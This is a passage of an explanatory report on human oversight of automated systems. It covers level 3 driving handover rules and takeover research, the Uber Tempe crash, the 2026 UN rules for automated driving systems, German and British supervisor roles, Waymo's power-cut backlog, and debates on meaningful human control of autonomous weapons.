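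Approved cars have stayed below the speed cap. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system for speeds up to 60 km/h in December 2021 and raised that limit to 95 km/h in December 2024. China, which has its own approval rules, conditionally permitted its first two level 3 models in December 2025, as 刘 reported.

The driver must switch the system on deliberately, while in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. Pedestrians and cyclists must be banned from the road, and a physical barrier must separate the two directions of traffic. The car must also have checked its own sensors, and the device that records whether the driver or the system was driving must be working.

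The driver doesn't need to watch the road, but the car must keep checking that the driver can take over. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, have shown the driver to be available in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns the driver immediately and must issue a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles.

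The car must recognise every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver, and it must then issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a sudden loss of lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand begins with a light and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. Films and games on the car's built-in screens must stop as soon as the demand begins.

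The driver can take over by pressing the off button with a hand on the wheel, or by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road. Steering with enough force also works, but Regulation 157 doesn't set a figure like the 50 newtons in Regulation 171. The manufacturer chooses a threshold of force and duration that varies with how attentive the driver seems, and has to justify it to the testers. This is meant to keep a driver who has just woken up and grabs at the wheel from sending the car into the next lane.

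If nobody responds, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the start of the demand to take over. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It should stop where the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder if it can get there. The driver can't use the system again without restarting the car.

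According to the introduction to the regulation, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the operative paragraphs allow two exceptions. The system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

The exceptions are still sensible, because some of these emergencies happen too fast for a person to react. If another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds the speed difference divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. If the other car is travelling 36 km/h (10 m/s) slower, that threshold is about 1.2 seconds. A driver reading a newspaper could not put it down and brake in that time, so the regulation requires the system to respond.

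### Ten seconds in metres

A car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. If nobody takes over, it also needs room to stop. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 4 m/s², that is 35 metres from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total | Time to standstill |
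|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, although the regulation lets it slow down earlier. If the driver falls asleep, the car can go much further. The availability check may take 30 seconds to fail and the warning may last another 15, so with a ten-second demand the car can travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop.

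The ten-second rule sets the minimum time the system must normally wait for the driver to respond before it starts the minimum risk manoeuvre. It doesn't guarantee that the driver will have ten seconds before reaching the hazard. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the driver has less time than that, and the system has to brake or swerve by itself while the transition demand is still active. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. This arrangement is safer than relying on the driver alone to prevent a crash within ten seconds, but it depends on the system handling the same situation that led it to issue the demand.

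### Hands on the wheel, and knowing what is around the car

Most measurements of takeover time come from simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off its own screens, but the car can't switch off a driver's phone. Phone use, which has one of the clearest effects on takeover time, is therefore left to national traffic law.

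A safety rule also has to work for slow drivers, so an average is the wrong figure to base it on. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grew along with the average. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites a range of two to 26 seconds from a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton. The drivers in that study faced no emergency and could take their time. The range therefore shows that some people will take much longer than ten seconds if nothing seems urgent, but not that they need 26 seconds when a car is shaking their seat to alert them. A car travelling at 130 km/h under Regulation 157 could have stopped before the slowest of these drivers took over.

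All these studies time an action, such as taking the wheel or pressing the brake. Understanding the traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving between seven and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20. The participants were watching the screen from the start of each clip, so these times don't include putting down a phone.

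Ten seconds is therefore plenty of time to take hold of the wheel, about enough to work out where the other cars are, and probably too little to judge how fast they are closing in. The procedure also gives drivers an odd incentive to take over before they have looked around properly. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and looks ahead passes the attentiveness check and ends the transition demand. They are then driving the car, even if they haven't yet noticed what is in the next lane. If they had waited, the system would have gone on driving for at least another seven seconds. A careful driver would use that time to look around before touching anything, but an alarm that gets more insistent after four seconds hardly encourages this.

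A newer test-track study is more reassuring. In *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), participants rode in an automated car for half an hour behind another vehicle, which then swerved to reveal an obstacle. The request to take over came 18 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle for some participants and nine seconds before for others. Both groups took about the same time to look up and take the wheel, and everyone avoided the obstacle, but those with the earlier request started steering and braking sooner. Nine seconds was enough for that manoeuvre, but a track with one obstacle is much simpler than a busy motorway in the rain, and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

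### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had a prototype automated driving system, and neither Regulation 157 nor Regulation 171 applied to it. But the woman behind the wheel had the same job that Regulation 171 gives every driver, which was to watch a system that usually worked and step in when it didn't.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was doing about 70 km/h and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software then kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch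 it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road anywhere other than at a crossing.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to act instead. The car didn't alert her until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Regulation 171 would not allow an assistance system to do this.

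The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her more slowly. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

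In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, while the technology and its maker largely escape it. One of the anthropologist's main cases is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in charge of an aircraft whose instruments disagreed, stalled it. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Without denying these mistakes, Elish argues that the design of the automation had shaped what the pilots could see and practise, and that accounts tend to leave this out.

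Tempe fits the description only in part, since the operator could have braked. But she otherwise had nothing to do. Calvert and colleagues quote operators of automated ship-positioning systems who described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", and a company that gives such work to a lone operator can expect some operators to reach for a phone. It seems right that she bore some blame, but it is harder to see why she alone bore it in court.

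Better monitoring would probably have reduced the operator's negligence, leaving less to punish. She had been looking down on and off throughout the trip, and a car that responded to repeated glances, or refused to drive itself if she kept ignoring its warnings, would probably have ended the habit long before the crash. A single warning after five seconds, however, might have come too late to save Herzberg, whom the system detected only 5.6 seconds before the impact.

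Monitoring works much less well when a driver is looking at the road but not thinking about it. UNECE's drafters admit in Regulation 171 that current systems can't directly detect this, and ETSC's objection to hands-off driving centres on it. There is good evidence for their concern. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable assistance system on a test track until the car met an obstacle it would not avoid. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still drove into the obstacle while looking at it. Many had apparently come to expect the car to deal with it.

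Pipkorn and colleagues used the same kind of obstacle, and none of the drivers in their automated car hit it, even though they had been free to ignore the road. The difference is probably that the car warned them it was about to stop driving. A driver under Regulation 171 may get no such warning, because a level 2 system can fail to detect a situation it can't handle. All 21 drivers who crashed would have passed a check of their hands and eyes, and would have been recorded as attentive and in control of the car, but not braking.

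## Driverless vehicles: the 2026 UN rules and the laws that replace the driver

If people supervise automation badly, regulators can require closer monitoring of them, as Regulation 171 does, or approve vehicles that don't need a supervisor. WP.29 set rules for such vehicles on 24 June 2026, when it adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both apply to automated driving systems from level 3 upwards, including systems that drive with nobody on board.

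### Two texts with different legal force

The two texts have nearly the same technical content. Regulation 185 comes under the 1958 agreement, like Regulations 157 and 171, while the Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. A law firm's briefing, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and explain in writing if it finds that it can't.

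Another law firm, Sidley, considers it almost certain in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will not copy the text into federal regulations, because US safety standards have to be specific and objective and much of the text is neither. China's delegate, by contrast, told GRVA in January 2026 that a national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

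Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News gave an estimate of "roughly one month" at the time of the vote. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Many older regulations assume that a vehicle has a driver, so expert groups also prepared 92 amendments to 88 of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

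### What the manufacturer has to prove

Regulation 157 sets figures for how hard a car may normally brake and how long it must wait for its driver to take over. The new texts contain few such figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's processes and evidence than on strict pass/fail tests. The general requirement is that the system be free of unreasonable risk and drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

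A manufacturer must set operating limits in advance, describing which roads the system may drive on, at what speeds, in what weather and light, and among what traffic. The rest of the application depends on these limits. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, with procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the vehicle's life and regular internal and external audits.

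The central document is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will avoid a pedestrian who crosses an unlit road away from any crossing. It would argue that the sensors detect such a person early enough and that the software predicts where they are going. The evidence might come from thousands of simulated crossings, a few dozen runs with a dummy on a test track, and records of night driving on public roads. The texts call for all three kinds of testing, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

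Uber could hardly have made that claim about its test car in Tempe, and an assessor who asked for the evidence would have found the gap. But assessors can overlook the same things designers do, so the manufacturer's duties continue after approval. It must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise its list of hazards accordingly. Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder.

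The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adoption but objected to the comparison with a careful human driver. The text doesn't define that driver's performance or explain how to show that a system matches it. The Alliance also complained that regulating a company's internal processes doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Carmakers have an interest in avoiding that kind of regulation, but they are right about the measurement problem. Careful drivers sometimes crash, and researchers are still working out how to measure their performance as a benchmark. Under Regulation 185, a country may have to accept a car because a foreign authority judged it careful enough.

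Fixed tests would be easier to compare, but it seems hard to write enough of them. Regulation 157 can use a formula for a car cutting in because motorways present a limited range of situations. A city also has cyclists, double-parked vans and police officers waving traffic through a red light. A guidance document is meant to help authorities judge the evidence consistently, but WP.29 will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

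### Drivers, fallback users and passengers

The UN texts define every user of an automated driving system as a human, so the software can't be the driver. The online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* sets out the definitions:

- An occupant is a user inside the vehicle.
- A driver carries out some or all of the real-time driving.
- A fallback user is an occupant whose job is to take over when the system asks.
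- A passenger is neither a driver nor a fallback user.

A person can move between these roles during a trip. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the texts also classify features rather than whole cars. A feature that needs a fallback user is an ADSF-1, and one that doesn't is an ADSF-2. A family car might have an ADSF-1 for motorways and an ADSF-2 that parks it after everyone has got out.

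For an ADSF-1, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. The user must be sitting correctly, able to drive and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a stop in a safe place.

The user must also be looking at the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group accepted an explanation that divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instrument display. Under this explanation, looking at one zone may be enough in some situations. This is more lenient about glances at the dashboard than the original Regulation 171, although someone who has just put down a book needs at least as good a view of the traffic as someone who was already supervising.

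The 2026 UN rules don't repeat the ten-second wait in Regulation 157. The Global Technical Regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, as Sidley notes, so a manufacturer has to choose a handover time and defend it in the safety case. A fixed time would suit some systems badly, since one that can keep driving through roadworks can give its user a minute to take over. But the time a manufacturer chooses depends heavily on whether it measures how soon users take the wheel or how soon they understand the traffic.

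Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed corrections in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They found that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins. They want the car's own films and games to stop at that moment, as Regulation 157 already requires, and the warnings to escalate if the user doesn't respond. Under their proposals, the system would release control gradually and could take it back if the person was driving unsafely. The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls, rather than touching the steering wheel.

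### Can an occupant override the system?

A driver can overpower the steering of a level 2 system, but in a vehicle with an automated driving system, turning the wheel may have no effect. Manufacturers must include safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system drives. This could prevent a child in the front seat from steering the car into a wall.

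The October proposals also address what should happen when an occupant asks the system to hand over. Suppose a man who has been drinking lets his car drive him home under an ADSF-2, and halfway there asks for the wheel. A reader could take the existing wording to mean that the system must start handing over whenever a user asks. Under the proposed wording, it would do so only if it could assess him as available to drive. That is clearly better for everyone else on the road, but it also makes a person's control of the car depend on a machine's assessment of that person, which is close to the reverse of Article 8 of the 1968 convention.

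When a vehicle has no fallback user, the UN rules don't require any human to be able to steer it, brake it or take over if it fails. Most of the remaining human control comes before the trip, when engineers design the system and officials approve its operating limits. The passenger can choose a destination and, if the vehicle has a stop button, request a stop, but the system determines where and how to stop. After the trip, the manufacturer has to investigate and report. Under Article 34bis, such a vehicle can still meet the requirement to have a driver.

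### Remote staff

Robotaxi companies employ people who assist their vehicles remotely, but the UN texts barely cover them. A fallback user has to be inside the vehicle, so a remote assistant can't be one. In spring 2026 the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects the original versions had not addressed.

The United Kingdom submitted a paper on the subject that October. GlobalAutoRegs describes its four categories, which give the remote worker very different amounts of power. In remote driving, the worker performs the driving task. In remote assistance, the worker supplies information while the system continues to drive. In remote fleet management, the worker watches without driving. Remote termination disables the automated feature until someone lifts the block. The paper suggests agreeing on definitions first, then possibly setting requirements for how a vehicle must behave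 when expected remote support doesn't arrive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's timetable allows until January 2029 for its final amendments.

Draft guidance on police and other road-safety officials does mention remote staff. A driverless vehicle must be able to respond when an officer orders it to move, and the manufacturer may arrange for a remote worker to intervene or for the officer to get in and drive. If a driverless taxi blocks a crash scene, the person with the most direct control could therefore be a police officer who has never seen the vehicle before.

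Whether anyone has to watch over a driverless vehicle therefore depends mainly on national law. Germany and the United Kingdom have both passed statutes on this, and their rules differ.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving amended the Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. It requires a natural person to act as technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). *Automated Driving Roles* notes that the law defines this role by its functions, so the supervisor may sit in a control room or in the vehicle. The supervisor doesn't steer and doesn't have to watch continuously.

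If a delivery lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid white line, the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule. Under the Act, it then puts itself into a minimal-risk state, which means stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must assess the proposal and release the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it wouldn't endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and remain in, or return to, the minimal-risk state.

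The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving function at any time, and must do so without undue delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. After a minimal-risk stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers without undue delay. The Act sets no limits in seconds for these duties. The vehicle must give its signals early enough for the supervisor to respond, and it must stop by itself if the radio link fails.

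This division of labour is sensible because the supervisor gets decisions that can wait, while the vehicle handles a child running into the road. But the supervisor's view depends on what the vehicle sends, and a supervisor who has approved 200 sensible proposals in a row may not examine the next one closely. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also strictly liable for harm the vehicle causes and must insure the supervisor.

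### The British user-in-charge, authorised entity and licensed operator

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* splits the driver's role between a person in the vehicle and one or two organisations. Every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle behaves when it drives itself. The entity must supply information, and it can be fined or lose its authorisation if the vehicle drives badly.

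Some vehicles need a user-in-charge, a qualified person who is in a position to take control but isn't exercising it. While the system drives, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but not for other matters such as its condition. A transition demand starts a "transition period", and the user-in-charge must take control before it ends. The Act doesn't set the period's length in seconds, but requires it to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. It also requires a signal that anyone who may lawfully be a user-in-charge can perceive, which would include a deaf driver. The vehicle must also deal safely with a user-in-charge who doesn't respond. The immunity ends with the transition period, so a person who slept through the demand could be responsible again for a car that was already stopping by itself.

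On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the operator's staffing and equipment largely to licensing regulations. *Automated Driving Roles* lists the full authorisation regime as not yet in operation.

| Role | What the person or company must be able to do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Assess and release a proposed manoeuvre, switch off the driving function, contact passengers after a safe stop | Without undue delay for switching off and contacting passengers; no figure in seconds |
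| User-in-charge (UK) | Take control from the driving position after a transition demand | By the end of the transition period, which must be long enough to prepare |
| Authorised self-driving entity (UK) | Ensure that the vehicle drives safely and legally | No reaction time, since the duty concerns design and performance |
| Licensed operator (UK) | Detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge | No figure in the Act |

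German law gives a named person specific powers over a specific vehicle. In Britain, the operator can be a company and has a broader duty, which might be easier to enforce if 50 vehicles get stuck at once. A regulator could ask why the company planned so poorly, without having to find one supervisor who reacted too slowly. But a passenger who needs help needs a person to answer, and the company's general duty doesn't guarantee that one is free.

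### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across large parts of the city. Reuters and other news outlets reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and that other vehicles had backed up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the roads.

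Waymo explained in a blog post three days later what had happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its assessment of the situation. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

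In the British paper's terms this was remote assistance, because Waymo's staff answer questions while the system keeps driving. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any one time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That can be enough on a normal day, when a few cars need help with separate problems such as a fallen tree or a confusing set of cones, but not when hundreds of cars meet the same problem within minutes. An operator that plans for average demand will have too few staff in the kind of emergency where blocked streets do the most harm.

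The remote workers had the authority to confirm and presumably knew how to do it, but they lacked time, and by default a car stayed where it was while it waited. Germany's minimal-risk state has much the same default, although the Act requires the vehicle to choose the safest possible place, which rules out the middle of a junction. Neither the German nor the British Act limits the number of vehicles per person.

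Waymo responded by reducing its reliance on human confirmation, which it had introduced as a precaution in its early days. It announced a software update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably right for an ordinary four-way stop, given how many the cars had already handled alone. Meanwhile, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, California's final 2026 rules distinguish more strictly between remote drivers and remote assistants, and leave manufacturers responsible for the assistants' qualifications and training, after the regulator dropped a plan for individual permits.

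### Is certified performance a substitute for an override?

Supporters of the new approach can point to the crash record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, and its cars drive only where it has chosen to operate, but the difference is far too large to dismiss. Remote assistants can't explain much of it, because they can't respond in the half-second before a collision. A passenger override would probably help little in those moments, and it would give drunk or frightened people a way to cause crashes.

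The case against is that a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car has nobody to appeal to, and a fine paid a year later comes too late to move a taxi that is blocking a fire engine. For people inside the vehicle, the worst combination would be a law that removed their power over it but kept them liable. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls for users not to be held responsible while the system drives, and warns against underestimating the demands on those who have to supervise or take over.

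The British and German statutes leave more than liability in place. A British regulator can suspend an authorisation, and a German supervisor can switch a vehicle off. But officials must first decide to suspend an authorisation, and switching off a taxi that is already stuck doesn't clear the road.

The argument for certified performance is strongest for hazards that develop in a second or two, when a person on the pavement is safer if the system brakes by itself. It is much weaker once the vehicle has stopped and the system can't determine what to do next. A human then has time to help, and may have information the software lacks, such as that the street ahead is on fire. This kind of control works only if somebody answers, so a regulator could require operators to show in the safety case what their vehicles will do when all those in a district request help at once and nobody responds. The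 British suggestion for a rule on missing remote support would be a start.

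## The phrase "meaningful human control" and the American alternative

An army can't test an autonomous weapon in the conditions it will face, the way a company can test a driverless taxi on the streets it will use. Hardly anyone on those streets is trying to deceive the taxi, but an enemy will move, hide and disguise its equipment. Campaigners against autonomous weapons focused on the person using the weapon rather than on how well it performs.

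Article 36 is named after a treaty provision that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and applied it to individual attacks. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, his later co-author Heather Roff recalls that his conditions for such control included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for those who plan and carry out the attack.

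The phrase was ambiguous from the start. Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that Article 36's 2013 paper on British policy used it in two ways. The paper asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which is a duty on whoever attacks. It also asked the government not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which would rule out some weapons even if a careful commander could keep control of every attack made with them.

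### Four elements and an open word

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016, gave the phrase four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
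- accountability to a certain standard

"Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. Where a system acts faster than people can, Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process may intervene instead of a human. A missile that destroys itself on leaving a set area would seem to qualify, although the only human contribution is setting the area.

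They are stricter about who must exercise judgment. The treaty rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a person must apply the law to each attack, at the lowest level of command where such legal judgments arise, so a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. A weapon also may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to.

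Requiring human control over each attack doesn't set a firm limit, because the law doesn't fix the size of an attack. One attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart the strikes may be or how long they may take. If a commander releases 40 munitions across a province over a day and calls it one attack, a single decision covers all of them. Roff and Moyes saw this danger and wanted the requirement of human control to stop the concept of an attack from expanding. But they set no maximum size, so their requirement still depends on how broadly "attack" is interpreted.

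They left "meaningful" open on purpose. They used the word mainly to signal that governments still have to define the necessary control together, and they considered where to draw the line a political choice. Roff later wrote that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It worked well for that purpose because a government could endorse it without knowing which of its own weapons it would have to give up. Denmark, for example, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. But engineers can't design a weapon to meet an undefined standard.

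### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the phrase using a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Agoraphobia can prevent that response, because someone who has it may see every reason to go outside and help a stranger and still be unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a person's mind to a system of people, procedures and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

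Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are near a target. The system would have to register their presence if they were there and their absence if they weren't. It must then act as the relevant people's reasons require.

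A good record in testing doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. That person doesn't have to be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a company can't satisfy tracing by arbitrarily naming someone, such as the operator in Uber's test car. The person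 needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility, which excludes most people who are controllers in name only.

Neither condition requires a human to approve anything while the machine runs. The tracking condition doesn't specify which humans' reasons count. A weapon that refused its operator's order to bomb a hospital could be under meaningful human control, because it would be following the reasons of the lawmakers who protected hospitals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under such control can still serve bad ends.

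Kozlovski objects that reasons don't always favour one action over another. This could happen when judging whether an attack is proportionate. Two conscientious officers could disagree about whether destroying a radar justifies the risk to three workers in the next building. If software settles the question the same way every time, it is hard to say whether the software is tracking anyone's reasons or just applying a tie-break that a programmer chose.

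### More control for some weapons than for others

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini take a more practical approach. They think it is a mistake to look for one level of control that suits every weapon. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, which would let a weapon choose targets for hours afterwards. A ban on all autonomy, on the other hand, would prohibit defences against incoming missiles that few people object to. Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

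1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Level 4 might be acceptable for a purely defensive system that shoots at objects. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the area and time are so limited that a human still in effect chooses the target.

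The levels are meant to ensure that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, that someone can be prosecuted for a war crime, and that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. If states can't agree on an exception, the stricter default applies. This rule is the scheme's main attraction for anyone who distrusts the militaries concerned, but it also makes those militaries unlikely to sign up.

### A radar beside a hospital

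A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area looking for a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without human intervention. Suppose a commander releases a similar munition at noon over a district where the enemy has three radars, all in empty fields. At five o'clock a crew parks one of them beside a hospital and switches it on. The munition detects the signal and attacks the radar.

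This fails the tracking condition. The commander had a strong reason not to strike there, but the munition detects radio signals and can't detect a hospital. Like the snow in the wolf photographs, the signal was a proxy, and it stopped indicating a lawful target when somebody moved the radar. The commander could come much closer to satisfying the condition by releasing the same munition for 20 minutes over fields that a scout had just checked. The system would then include the scout and the commander, who can respond to the presence of a hospital.

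Tracing may well succeed even for the nine-hour flight. If the commander knew the munition couldn't recognise hospitals, responsibility for the strike goes back to the decision at noon. If the manufacturer had promised it could, responsibility may lie with the manufacturer. Either way, somebody is to blame for an attack that nobody controlled in the relevant sense, which is a good reason to require tracking as well.

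Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, the munition needs more control because it is an offensive weapon that loiters and searches for targets of opportunity near civilians. A person would have to choose the target at five o'clock, using a video link to see it, and might then notice the hospital. But radar crews belong to units that may well have jamming equipment, and if they cut the link the attack can't go ahead, which protects the hospital but makes the weapon far less useful.

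The two accounts differ on the use of a munition without a radio link in an empty desert. It might meet the tracking condition if civilians could not plausibly turn up. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to approve each target, unless the flight was very short and the area very small. Their requirement is easier to inspect, since a weapon either waits for approval or doesn't. It also relies on the person to examine the target properly before approving it, so they ask for training and understandable displays.

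Britain once made a similar choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that an early version of its Brimstone missile, which searched for targets by itself inside a designated area, didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could select the target.

### Why the Pentagon wrote "judgment"

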